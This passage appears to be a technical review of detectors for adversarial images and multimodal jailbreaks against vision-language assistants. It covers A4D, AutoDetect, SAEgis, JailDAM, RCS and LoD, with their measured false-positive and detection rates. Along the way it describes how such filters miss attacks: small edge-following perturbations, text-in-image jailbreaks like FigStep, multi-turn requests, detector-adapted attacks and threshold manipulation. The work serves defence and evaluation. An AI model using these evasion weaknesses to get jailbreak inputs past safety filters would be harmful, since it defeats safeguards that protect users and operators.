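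A detector can use CLIP to score an image without the attacked classifier. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, found that perturbations measurably shift CLIP's embedding even when they were made for another model, and that larger perturbations shift it further. Their simple baseline scores an image by its distance to the end point of this shift. Unlike a score based on distance from clean images, it therefore requires some knowledge of where attacks move the embedding.

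The full method, A4D, compares each image with ten phrases such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It takes the ten cosine similarities for 200 clean images, puts them on a common scale, and finds the direction in which they vary most. A new image's score is its position along that direction. The paper gives only AUROC, so the detection rates in this table are estimates from the equal-spread formula. The images come from Tiny-ImageNet, and the A4D figures are for attacks on the DeiT-Small classifier.

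| Attack | Distance baseline, AUROC | Estimated detection rate at 5% | A4D, AUROC | Estimated detection rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 0.94 | 70% | 0.99 | 96% |
| PGD | 0.89 | 54% | 0.98 | 90% |
| AutoAttack (several attacks combined) | 0.88 | 50% | 0.98 | 92% |
| BIM (repeated steps) | 0.82 | 37% | 0.98 | 88% |
| Square (coloured squares) | 0.85 | 44% | 0.98 | 89% |
| DeepFool (smallest change) | 0.67 | 15% | 0.79 | 30% |
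| Carlini–Wagner (smallest change) | 0.66 | 15% | 0.77 | 28% |

The first five attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255. MagNet's reconstruction-error detector caught only about 1% of attacked images on Tiny-ImageNet. The tests differ, but the gap between MagNet and the CLIP detector is so wide that the choice of score must matter. Pixel error measures only the size of a perturbation, while CLIP seems to respond to how noisy it looks.

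Krakover and colleagues attribute the results in the last two rows to the shape of the perturbations. Those of the five stronger attacks resemble random noise, while those of DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner follow the edges of objects in the picture. The researchers confirmed this by correlating the edges of each perturbation with those of its image. An edge that is slightly stronger or weaker looks like ordinary image content. But DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner perturbations are also meant to be as small as possible, and the correlation doesn't separate the effect of their shape from that of their size.

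A4D may therefore mostly detect noise. A classical wavelet-based noise estimate, which doesn't use CLIP, had an AUROC of 0.96 for FGSM and 0.51 for Carlini–Wagner on the same classifier. On another classifier, ResNet34, the noise estimate beat A4D on FGSM, 0.996 to 0.947. A4D's advantage over the noise estimate is largest on Square and on the two attacks that make the smallest changes.

A4D's results also depend on choices that a developer couldn't make in the same way against an unknown attack. Krakover and colleagues picked the phrases by hand, based on how well they worked on validation data. They included "An image with noise", while "A noisy image" separated none of the attacks. They also used attacked images to choose how to combine the ten similarities, and the figures they report for that choice are identical to the final results for DeiT-Small. Those results may therefore be somewhat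 optimistic. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the newest of the four classifiers, the AUROC for Carlini–Wagner was 0.63, which corresponds to an estimated detection rate of 12%.

### Patches

Averaging the reconstruction error over a whole image dilutes the error from a manipulated patch, so *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) scores each image by its worst-reconstructed region. An autoencoder trained on everyday photographs first reconstructs the image. AutoDetect then slides a 25 × 25 pixel window over the errors, one pixel at a time, and uses the highest mean error in any window as the anomaly score. The researchers designed the method to find manipulated images in a training set before a developer trains an object detector on it, but a filter could apply the same score to incoming images.

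A colourful, slightly transparent patch of 25 × 25 pixels was pasted at a random place in images of 320 × 320 pixels, covering 0.6% of the area. The AUROC was 0.965 on MS COCO and 0.970 on VOC2007, both sets of everyday photographs, and 0.941 on a small set of military and civilian vehicles. The paper gives no detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

AutoDetect reached a reported accuracy of 95% on VOC2007 at one threshold. The test set had equal numbers of clean and patched images, so the detection rate was about 90 percentage points higher than the false-positive rate. The filter therefore caught at least 90% of the patched images and blocked at most 10% of the clean ones. With two normal distributions of equal spread and an AUROC of 0.970, accuracy could be at most 91%, so the formula understates AutoDetect's performance at that threshold.

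That threshold of 0.95 applies to a normal distribution fitted to the errors of single windows, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate of 5% for whole images. Each image has 87,616 overlapping windows, and one window above the threshold is enough to flag it. To block 5% of clean images, an operator has to rank them by their largest window error and set the threshold from that list.

Patch size matters a great deal. With the window at 25 × 25 pixels, the results on MS COCO were:

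| Patch width in pixels | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the window covered | 16% | 36% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

A small patch shares its window with accurately reconstructed background, which lowers the window's mean error. AutoDetect keeps only the largest mean, so a patch affects the score only if its window has a higher mean than the highest in the original image, which might come from foliage or lettering. Shrinking the window to 10 pixels raised the AUROC for 10-pixel patches, but only to 0.63, and lowered it for 25-pixel patches to 0.80.

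Liezenga and colleagues suggest that such small patches may be too weak to matter, but their own attack experiments give some reason to doubt this. When they doctored 30% of the training images for one object detector, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate of any size they tried, at 39%. However, they suspect that the false labels in the doctored data, rather than the patch, caused many of these errors.

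Detection also depends on the patch's contrast. A black-and-white chequerboard was the easiest of three patches to detect. A picture of a banana with a white border was the hardest, since the autoencoder can reconstruct much of it well.

PatchCore, a method from factory inspection, compares regions of an image with stored features from clean images, using features from an ordinary image classifier. Its AUROC on MS COCO was about 0.5, no better than chance. Liezenga and colleagues think its store of clean features was too small for such varied scenes, and memory limits had forced them to build it from 5% of the training images. This result is a reason to doubt that comparing CLIP's tile vectors would catch patches, although CLIP's features might do better and nobody tested them here.

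### Detectors that have learned from attacks

The two detectors with the highest measured detection rates use attacked images during development, so they are not OOD detectors in the strict sense, even where the threshold is set using only clean images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far use CLIP to compare each image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. They condense the 70 similarity scores into 43 numbers, which they call a response profile. Some of these numbers describe how the scores are distributed. Others measure how far the scores are from those of clean images, or how much they change when the image is shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. They then train a small network to tell clean profiles from attacked ones.

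The attacks target CLIP's own classification of the image. On CIFAR-10, with PGD changes of up to 0.04 per pixel (about 10/255), the full detector caught 92.9% of attacked images at a 5% false-positive rate. With only the basic statistics of the similarities, it caught 74.1%. Adding measurements of the response to small image changes raised this to 88.3%, the largest gain from any single group of measurements. These measurements work on the same principle as MagNet's second detector and require running CLIP on four versions of each image, which took about 29 milliseconds, compared with 6 for a simple distance score.

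For the remaining attacks, the paper reports only AUROC. A detector trained on PGD alone also detected four other attacks, but unevenly, with AUROCs from 0.90 to 0.998 across three datasets and three encoders. Under the formula, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a detection rate of about 57% at a 5% false-positive rate.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, which works inside a vision-language assistant. Its sparse autoencoder rebuilds the assistant's internal activations, rather than the image, from 32,768 learned features, of which only 64 are active at a time. SAEgis counts how many features from a selected group an image activates. The researchers also tried the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error as an anomaly score, but it differed negligibly between clean and attacked images.

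Selecting the features requires attacked images. The researchers compared 800 clean images with 100 attacked ones and kept the 256 features whose activity rose most under attack. They then used another 100 clean images to set the threshold for a 2% false-positive rate. The test used 100 clean images and 100 attacked images, with perturbations that make the assistant describe something the picture doesn't show.

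The paper reports precision and recall. Recall is the detection rate, and because the two groups are equally large, the false-positive rate follows from both. These are the results for FOA-Attack, one of the two newer attacks tested, with features from three layers of the assistant combined:

| Images for selecting features and threshold | Test images | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
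| Everyday (NIPS17) | the same kind | 1% | 100% |
| Everyday (LLaVA) | the same kind | 2% | 99% |
| Medical | the same kind | 5% | 92% |
| Everyday (NIPS17) | medical | 1% | 92% |
| Everyday (LLaVA) | medical | 2% | 93% |
| Medical | everyday (NIPS17) | 22% | 100% |
| Medical | everyday (LLaVA) | 16% | 99% |

In the last two rows, the filter catches nearly every attack but also blocks about a fifth of clean images. The paper describes its threshold as flagging at most 2% of clean images, but that limit fails here because the threshold was set on medical images and applied to everyday ones. In every test where the false-positive rate stayed at or below 2%, the combined version caught 90% to 100% of attacks.

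With features selected on an older attack, the version that reads only the layer passing visual information to the language model caught just 28% to 58% of images from the two newer attacks. Reading only an early layer, which responds to textures and edges, caught 83% to 98%. The researchers suspect that attacks change the overall content in different ways but leave similar traces in fine texture. Combining three layers raised the detection rate to 90% to 99%, but a developer can't know in advance whether the next attack will also leave such traces.

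### What gets through

A detector catches a manipulation that shifts an image's score by more than the scores of clean images vary. Noise across the whole image shifts a CLIP-based score this far, as does a large, high-contrast patch for a local reconstruction error. The smallest perturbations that still fool the filter barely change either kind of score, because they alter little and follow structures already in the image. Small or plain patches are hard to detect because their reconstruction error is similar to that of clean regions that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

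A manipulation can be easy to see and still go undetected. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) simulates three attacks on a self-driving car's cameras: sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser and blur the picture, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips, and faint perturbations that make the vision system register objects that aren't there. The paper also examines whether these frames stand out as anomalies, using kernel PCA, a method that models the usual pattern of image features. In a plot of the results, the blurred frames partly separated from the clean ones, but the frames with coloured strips and those with faint perturbations lay among the clean frames.

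This is only weak evidence, because it rests on a plot. The AUCs that the paper lists for kernel PCA (1.0 for blur, about 0.63 for interference and 0.5 for the phantom objects) don't measure how well the scores rank the images, because they match the average of two rates at a single setting. The method labelled more than 99% of clean frames as interference at that setting, which therefore yields no usable detection rate. AD² itself, a network trained on examples of all three attacks, labelled nearly every test frame correctly, but the test included only those attacks.

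None of these tests included text embedded in a picture. An autoencoder will probably reconstruct a malicious instruction as well as any other writing, because the meaning of a sentence doesn't make its letters harder to copy. CLIP's embedding may shift towards whatever the words name, but the same would happen with a photograph of an ordinary sign.

### What these rates assume

The measured rates come from small or narrow tests. A detection rate of 92% on 100 attacked images is consistent with a true rate of about 85% to 96%. Two false alarms among 100 clean images are consistent with a true false-positive rate of about 0.5% to 7%. The SAEgis results therefore can't confirm that a filter meets its 2% false-positive target, let alone a stricter one.

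The attacks also have a fixed strength. A4D's high AUROCs apply to changes of 8/255, and the Carlini–Wagner results show that detection can be lower when an attack needs smaller changes. Liezenga and colleagues pasted their patches in digitally, and they note that a printed patch photographed at an angle or in poor light might give different results. If a filter receives mostly weaker attacks or printed patches, its detection rate could be much lower than these tests suggest at the same false-positive rate.

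Most of the attacks were also not designed to evade the detector, and detection rates fall when an attacker tries to evade it. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests on CIFAR-10, the response profiles averaged an AUROC of about 0.99 against ordinary attacks and 0.79 against adapted ones. Distance to the nearest clean CLIP embeddings reached only 0.69 against attacks adapted to it.

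## Why do these detectors block ordinary scenes, and what reduces it?

An OOD detector can meet its 5% false-positive target and still work badly for some people, because the clean images it blocks are mostly the busiest and least common ones. Someone who works with hedges or X-rays may have nearly every picture blocked. The detector can also miss the target if the images it receives differ from the calibration set.

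### Detailed scenes

An autoencoder can store a clear sky in a small part of its code, but foliage, a crowd or a page of small print contains more detail than the code can hold, so the decoder outputs a blurry image.

Suppose smooth areas of a picture have a mean squared error of 0.001 and detailed areas 0.015. If detail covers a share $b$ of the picture, its score is

$$s = 0.001 + 0.014\,b .$$

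In the earlier illustration, errors on clean images had a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.003, which put the 5% false-positive threshold at about 0.0099. At that threshold, the filter blocks any picture with detail over more than about 64% of its area, so it would block a photograph of a woodland path every time. A perturbation of 8/255 adds at most 0.001 to the error, as much as extra detail over 7% of the picture, so one more tree in the background can raise the score more than an attack does.

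Jiang and colleagues found the same tendency in unfamiliar photographs. Scoring the worst region, as AutoDetect does, only shifts the false alarms to pictures with one very detailed spot, such as a shop sign in front of a plain wall.

A developer can correct for detail by estimating each picture's complexity from its compressed file size, as Jiang and colleagues do, and subtracting the error that clean images of that complexity usually have. If complexity explains 80% of the variance in clean errors, the remaining standard deviation is $0.003 \times \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.0013$, and the 8/255 perturbation amounts to about 0.75 standard deviations instead of 0.33. The share of these attacks that the filter catches at a 5% false-positive rate then rises from 9% to 18%, and busy scenes no longer account for most of the false alarms. But noise also makes a file harder to compress, so the correction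 subtracts some of the error added by any attack that looks like noise.

### Harmless subjects missing from the reference images

CLIP distance depends much less on pixel detail than reconstruction error does. Its false alarms come mostly from subjects missing from the reference images, and a random collection misses many subjects. If a subject appears in one clean image in 1,000, a random collection of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. A score based on the fifth-nearest image needs at least five examples of the subject. A collection of 1,000 images has fewer than five in more than 99% of cases, and a collection of 10,000 has fewer than five in about 3%.

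If the calibration images come from the same traffic it screens, the filter still blocks about 5% of clean images overall, and most of those show rare subjects. The 5% target no longer holds when the developer takes both the reference and the calibration images from elsewhere, such as a public dataset, because both sets may then lack whole subject areas.

### JailDAM

Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, present a detector with exactly this weakness. It looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a vision-language assistant into giving answers its developers have forbidden, and it scores the picture and the accompanying text together. JailDAM combines CLIP embeddings with reconstruction error:

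1. The language model GPT-4o turns written rules about harmful content into short concepts, such as "Drug trafficking" or "Data breaches", with 40 for each category of harm.
2. CLIP converts the concepts into vectors, which form a memory $P$.
3. For each new input $S$, JailDAM compares the CLIP embedding $E(S)$ with every vector in the memory, separately for the text and the image:
$$z = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{E(S)\,P^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$
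4. An autoencoder trained only on benign inputs, meaning clean images with harmless text, rebuilds the combined list of similarities. Its mean squared error is the anomaly score.

The factor $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, keeps the similarities in a moderate range. A high score means that an input's pattern of similarities differs from those of the benign training inputs. The input doesn't have to resemble any of the unsafe concepts in the memory, so a harmless picture of an unfamiliar subject can also score high.

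JailDAM updates its memory while in use. It subtracts a weighted sum of the most similar memory vectors from a new input's embedding, then replaces the least-used concept with the remainder. The paper's method description has a strong match with the memory trigger this update, but its overview diagram has a weak match trigger it. No person checks the input first in either version, so a harmless but unusual picture could presumably enter the memory as an unsafe concept.

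Nian and colleagues tested JailDAM on 528 jailbreak inputs and 218 benign inputs from MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills. Its overall AUROC was 0.955, and it beat the second-best method by an average of 0.10 across the datasets. One of the three sources of attacks was FigStep, which writes the harmful request into the picture as text. JailDAM's AUROC on FigStep was 0.961, apparently a good result against embedded text. A second table in the paper, on the effect of the memory updates, lists lower figures for the same method: 0.945 on FigStep, and 0.873 on another source, JailBreakV-28K, compared with 0.947 in the main table. Without the updates, the AUROC was 0.838 on FigStep and 0.853 on JailBreakV-28K.

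### The re-test on medical images

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tests JailDAM on new kinds of benign input. The researchers trained its autoencoder on 80% of MM-Vet. In a test like the original, with the remaining 20% as the benign inputs and one of the original attack collections, the AUROC was 0.913. They then added two new benign sources without retraining the model: VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical images, and a set of instructions without pictures. The AUROC fell to 0.706.

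The average scores explain most of the drop:

| Inputs | Average reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Benign, familiar (MM-Vet) | 0.099 |
| Unsafe | 0.158 |
| Benign, medical (VQA-RAD) | 0.166 |

The medical inputs scored slightly higher on average than the unsafe ones, and the two sets of scores overlapped almost completely. A threshold low enough to block most of the unsafe inputs therefore also blocks most of the medical ones. The instructions without pictures scored lower and were blocked less often.

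Precision, the share of flagged inputs that were unsafe, fell from 95% to 57%. Part of that fall may reflect the larger number of benign inputs in the second test. AUROC doesn't depend on how many inputs of each kind there are, so it is better evidence here.

The original protocol could hide the problem because its benign training and test inputs all came from MM-Vet, while its attacks came from other datasets. A detector could do well just by recognising MM-Vet. If it gave every MM-Vet input a low score and all other inputs high scores from the same distribution, its AUROC would be 1 on the original test. If half of the benign test inputs came from elsewhere, its AUROC would fall to 0.75, because it couldn't distinguish those inputs from attacks.

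The researchers also showed that the original test was easy. They measured plain Mahalanobis distance from 414 benign inputs in an expanded MM-Vet, using embeddings from FLAVA, a general model for images and text. This method reached an AUROC of 0.977, higher than JailDAM's 0.955. On their own broader benchmark, the best classifiers they trained on FLAVA embeddings of both benign and malicious examples reached only about 0.62.

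The benign test inputs in that benchmark come from three sources, none of them MM-Vet. JailDAM's AUROC on the benchmark was 0.789. At the chosen threshold, JailDAM caught 71% of the malicious inputs and blocked 27% of the benign ones. More than half of the inputs are text only, so these figures don't measure an image filter alone.

Replacing the clean test set can change a result even when nothing else changes. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe a detector called LoD. At each layer of an assistant, a small classifier estimates how unsafe the input looks to the assistant, and an autoencoder trained on safe inputs rebuilds the list of estimates. Liang and colleagues tested it and several other detectors on the same five attacks with two different sets of 400 safe inputs. These are the average AUROCs when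 the assistant was LLaVA, an openly available model:

| Detector | Safe inputs from SEED-Bench | Safe inputs from MM-Vet2 |
|---|---|---|
| LoD | 0.9999 | 0.980 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.867 | 0.807 |
| GradSafe | 0.730 | 0.608 |
| JailGuard | 0.729 | 0.481 |

LoD's small drop in AUROC, from 0.9999 to 0.980, matters at a strict threshold. By the equal-spread formula, it lowers the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate from nearly 100% to about 72%. Scores don't always drop, since HiddenDetect improved from 0.676 to 0.816 with another assistant, Qwen2.5-VL.

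### A robot that succeeds with an unfamiliar box

An unfamiliar scene isn't necessarily difficult for the system behind the filter. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) tested detectors meant to warn when a robot is about to fail. In one simulated task, two mobile robots close a box together. One detector measures how far the CLIP embeddings of the camera images lie from those of earlier runs. It adds up the scores over the run and warns when the total passes a threshold, which Agia set at the 95th percentile of 50 successful runs with familiar boxes.

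Agia then changed the size and proportions of the box. The robots still succeeded in 41% of these runs, and the CLIP detector gave a warning in every one of them. This is a true-negative rate of 0.00, or a false-positive rate of 100%. Two other image embeddings did no better:

| What the detector measures | Successes flagged, familiar boxes | Successes flagged, unfamiliar boxes | Failures flagged, unfamiliar boxes |
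|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP embeddings | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Embeddings from an image classifier | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Embeddings from the robots' own controller | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Consistency of the planned movements | 6% | 7% | 99% |

The CLIP detector's true-negative rate is 0.68 when Agia pools familiar and unfamiliar successful runs, but this average understates the problem.

Adding up scores over a run probably made the false alarms worse. If every frame's score rises by 0.4 standard deviations, a single-frame threshold set for 5% false positives blocks 11% of frames. Over 100 independent frames, the total rises by 100 × 0.4 = 40, but its standard deviation is only $\sqrt{100} = 10$. The total therefore rises by 4 of its own standard deviations, and a 5% threshold on it flags 99% of runs. The effect is weaker in practice because neighbouring camera frames are far from independent,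 but a filter that sums scores over a video will still react strongly to a small, lasting change.

The detector in the last row compares the movements the controller plans at one moment with those it plans a moment later. It barely reacted to the new boxes because it checks the controller's behaviour instead of the picture. Embedding distance performed strongly on another task, in which a robot pushes an object across a surface. According to Agia, unusual scenes in that task happened to coincide with failure.

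### When all the scores move

Lighting, a new camera or stronger compression can change every image a little, including those of familiar subjects. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold blocks 5% of them, which places it 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean later rises by $\Delta$ standard deviations, the false-positive rate becomes

$$1 - \Phi(1.645 - \Delta).$$

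For $\Delta = 1$ this is about 26%. Stricter thresholds suffer more in proportion:

| Rise in the mean score | 5% threshold | 1% threshold | 0.1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 13% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 standard deviation | 26% | 9% | 1.8% |
| 2 standard deviations | 64% | 37% | 14% |

The false-positive rate can also rise while the mean score stays the same. If the standard deviation of the scores grows by half, a threshold set to block 5% of ordinary images blocks 14% of them. More calibration images of the old kind don't help, because they only locate the old threshold more precisely. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply after this change either.

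A small change in the images can shift scores by one standard deviation, which is 0.003 in the reconstruction example. Random sensor noise with a standard deviation of 14 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale adds that much error if the autoencoder removes the noise from its copy. A grainy camera at dusk could produce this much noise. Blur usually lowers the error, so the filter blocks fewer clean images than intended, which nobody is likely to complain about, but it also misses more attacks.

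The best measurements come from a neighbouring field. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, studied detectors of AI-generated video. Unlike OOD detectors, these learn from both real and generated clips. The thresholds work the same way, though. Each one blocked 5% of the real clips held out from the detector's own benchmark, and the researchers then applied it to real clips from other public collections. These are the shares of real clips that four detectors flagged after training on a benchmark called GenVidBench:

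| What the detector reads | AIGVDBench | MSR-VTT | Kinetics-400 | DVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP embeddings of the frames | 17% | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| WaveRep's final scores, based on pixel traces | 7% | 7% | 3% | 27% |
| WaveRep's internal features | 4% | 81% | 15% | 33% |
| ReStraV, how features change between frames | 5% | 28% | 3% | 5% |

Every detector's false-alarm rate far exceeded 5% on at least one collection, but no collection was a problem for all of them. When the researchers trained on AIGVDBench instead, using WaveRep's internal features caused false alarms on every video in MSR-VTT.

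Some of these false alarms came from the videos' format or frame rate rather than their content. DVF's real clips use an older video format, and WaveRep's final scores flagged 24% to 27% of them, depending on the training benchmark. After the same clips were converted to the common H.264 format, WaveRep flagged at most 6%. ReStraV is sensitive to frame rate. When trained on AIGVDBench, it flagged 5% of that benchmark's real clips after a plain conversion and 72% after a reduction to 8 frames per second. No processing step changed CLIP's false-alarm rate by more than 7 percentage points. That is encouraging for a CLIP-based image filter, although this test used summaries of many frames and a classifier that had been trained on generated clips.

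Cakiroglu and colleagues also checked whether the distance between two collections predicts the size of the errors. They measured distance by how easily a classifier could tell the real clips in one collection from those in the other, using the motion data stored in video files. For a detector based on the same motion data, all the large errors occurred between distant collections, but two very distant pairs had hardly any error. A large distance is therefore a reason to measure the false-positive rate again, but it doesn't reliably predict the result.

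### Changing the images and the reference collection

The easiest fix is to convert every image, including the calibration images, to the same file format, size and compression setting before scoring it. In the video study, this was enough for WaveRep's final scores, which then flagged at most 9% of any collection. It also reduced CLIP's highest rate from 17% to 13%, but ReStraV still flagged 43% of MSR-VTT. A shared conversion can't restore what an earlier one removed, such as the missing frames in MSR-VTT. It may also remove part of a faint perturbation, which makes the attack harder to detect and possibly less effective.

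Adding the missing subjects to the reference data can reduce these false blocks. With a nearest-neighbour score, a hospital's developer can add embeddings of a few hundred X-rays so that new X-rays have close neighbours. The developer should also add X-rays to the calibration set and recalculate the threshold. An autoencoder needs retraining, and a more varied training set may make it better at reconstructing images in general, including those it should reconstruct badly.

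Adding training data helps only if the new data covers what the existing data lacked. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained their motion-based detector on each of GenVidBench's two collections of real videos, then on both together, and tested it on AIGVDBench. The AUROC was 0.480 and 0.496 with one collection and 0.488 with both, so combining them made no difference. Both collections came from YouTube and had the same format and frame rate.

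Each addition also enlarges the region that counts as ordinary, so after the developer adds X-rays, a manipulated X-ray has close neighbours too. The developer has to check the new images for manipulation.

### Changing the threshold

If the operator knows where an image comes from, each camera or type of scene can have its own threshold. Suppose 80% of a camera's images come from daytime and 20% from night, and night scores are 2 standard deviations higher. An attack adds another 2 standard deviations at any hour. Both of the following settings block 5% of clean images overall:

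| | Clean, day | Clean, night | Attacks, day | Attacks, night | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared threshold | 0.3% | 24% | 24% | 90% | 37% |
| Separate thresholds | 5% | 5% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

Using separate thresholds for day and night images removes most of the false alarms at night. It also catches more attacks in total, because a shared threshold has to be high enough for night images, which makes it far too high for day images. The increase in attacks caught depends on attacks arriving mostly by day, as the clean images do.

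Each group needs its own calibration set, and the operator has to identify the group reliably. A camera's serial number is safe enough, but if the filter classifies images as day or night from the picture itself, an attacker can darken an image to get the higher night threshold.

Cakiroglu and colleagues measured what a new threshold costs. They set it on half of the real clips from the new benchmark, between 231 and 3,000 clips, and tested it on the other half. This brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, as it must when both halves come from the same source. The detection rates fell by very different amounts:

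| What the detector reads | False-positive rate, old threshold | Detection rate, old threshold | Detection rate, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion data in the video file | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| CLIP embeddings | 9% | 40% | 35% |
| ReStraV | 9% | 39% | 22% |
| WaveRep's final scores | 5% | 95% | 93% |
| WaveRep's internal features | 8% | 99% | 99% |

The motion-based detector lost more than half of its detections, but even before that it was only slightly better than blocking at random, since it blocked 18% of real clips and 23% of generated ones. The researchers also tried removing the features that separate the old real clips from the new ones. This worked no better than an existing method for aligning the features of two datasets, and the features to remove differed for every pair of collections.

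**Reweighted calibration** helps when the kinds of image stay the same but their proportions change. The developer gives each calibration image $x_i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\text{how common such images are in use}}{\text{how common they are in the calibration set}}$$

and chooses the lowest threshold $t$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\,s(x_i) > t} w_i + w_{\text{new}} \;\le\; a\left(\sum_i w_i + w_{\text{new}}\right),$$

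where $a$ is the target false-positive rate and $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the image under test. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

Suppose that in winter, half of the images in the camera example are taken at night. The shared threshold, about 2.7 standard deviations above the daytime mean, would block 12% of clean images. Reweighting the calibration set to match gives day images a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and night images a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold then rises to about 3.3 and blocks 5% of clean images again, but it still blocks about 10% of clean night images.

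Large weights make the threshold less precise. The reweighted set is worth roughly $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$ equally weighted images, which is 640 for the 1,000 images in this example. If only 20 of the 1,000 had been taken at night, it would be 78. Reweighting can't help if the set has no night images, and for the same reason it can't fix JailDAM's trouble with medical images.

The weights are also hard to estimate when the groups have no labels. A developer can train a classifier to distinguish recent traffic from calibration images and use its odds as weights. But if the recent traffic contains many attacks, clean images that resemble the attacks get large weights, and the threshold rises to let those clean images through.

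Human review lets an operator correct a threshold without knowing what changed. Suppose a filter blocks 900 of 10,000 images and reviewers find that 880 of these are clean. If nearly all of the 9,100 passed images are clean too, there are about 9,980 clean images, and the false-positive rate is 8.8%. To reduce it to 5%, or 499 false alarms, the operator raises the threshold to the 500th-highest score among the clean images.

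Lowering a threshold takes more work because the reviewers also need to see images that passed. They can check a random 2% of those images and count each one as 50. An operator who updates the threshold every day needs an error bound that holds for all the updates together.

Human review takes time and can miss attacks, because people can't see a faint perturbation. Reviewers who judge by eye will label many of these attacks as clean, and each such label raises the threshold. An attacker could also raise it by submitting many odd but harmless pictures. Reviewers therefore need another test for manipulation, and the operator should limit how far the threshold can move without a separate check.

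### Comparing with malicious examples

All the repairs so far keep a score that measures only distance from clean images. Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), the method that the JailDAM re-test introduces, subtracts the distance to malicious examples. In its nearest-neighbour version, the score is

$$s(x) = \|z - z^{\text{benign}}_{(k)}\|_2 - \|z - z^{\text{malicious}}_{(k)}\|_2 ,$$

where $z$ is the vector of the new input and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest example of each kind, with $k = 50$. An unfamiliar harmless input lies far from both kinds, so the two distances roughly cancel. Here are four invented cases:

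| Input | Distance to benign examples | Distance to malicious examples | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and harmless | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Known kind of attack | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar and harmless | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| New kind of attack | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If a detector uses only distance from benign examples, any threshold that blocks the known attack also blocks the unfamiliar harmless input. The contrastive score separates the two inputs at a threshold of 1.

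The researchers first applied the idea to JailDAM itself. They trained one autoencoder on benign inputs and another on malicious ones, and used the difference between the two errors as the score. They then built the full method, which reads the assistant's internal state just before it starts to answer and compresses it to 256 numbers, with a network trained to push benign and malicious inputs apart. The results on the broader benchmark, with LLaVA as the assistant for the full method, were:

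| Method | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 0.789 | 71% | 27% |
| JailDAM with two autoencoders | 0.915 | 93% | 24% |
| RCS, nearest neighbours | 0.977 | 94% | 10% |
| RCS, Mahalanobis distance | 0.986 | 97% | 15% |

The second autoencoder greatly raised JailDAM's AUROC but barely changed its false-positive rate. The researchers chose thresholds that maximise a mixture of accuracy measures instead of fixing the false-positive rate, so most of the improvement appeared as a higher detection rate. The equal-spread formula gives a rough comparison at a 5% false-positive rate, where JailDAM would catch about 31% of the malicious inputs and the two-autoencoder version about 62%. The formula fits JailDAM well, predicting a 70% detection rate at the measured false-positive rate.

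The full method is better still, but its false-positive rate varies between training runs. Over 20 runs, the nearest-neighbour version's rate was 10%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-VL as the assistant, both versions blocked between 18% and 25% of benign inputs, depending on the layer. The extra computation takes at most 5.5% of the time the assistant needs to process the input, but the operator needs access to the assistant's internal state.

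RCS needed 1,000 malicious examples for training, whereas Nian and colleagues designed JailDAM to work without any. Some of what RCS learns carries over to new attacks. The benchmark's training data included two kinds of attack from JailBreakV-28K, and the test used a third. But both versions of RCS initially failed on attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns of a conversation. Adding five to ten examples of these attacks to the training data improved performance dramatically.

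The last row of the invented table shows why such failures are possible. A new attack that resembles nothing in either collection gets the same score as a harmless picture of a new subject, so a filter that passes one will also pass the other. An operator can send inputs that lie far from both collections to a slower check. This keeps some protection against new attacks, but the slower check must also process the unfamiliar harmless pictures.

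## What does the false-positive rate mean for a filter in daily use?

The share of a filter's alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the false-positive rate and the detection rate. Suppose a filter checks a million images a day and 100 of them are manipulated. Here is one day at two settings:

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Clean images blocked | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
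|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 49,995 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

With $\pi$ for the share of images that are manipulated, $D$ for the detection rate and $a$ for the false-positive rate, the last column is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)\,a} .$$

At a detection rate of 50%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.005% for half of the alarms to be real. The conformal rule needs at least 19,999 calibration images to set a threshold for that rate. The score would also need an AUROC of about 0.997, according to the equal-spread formula.

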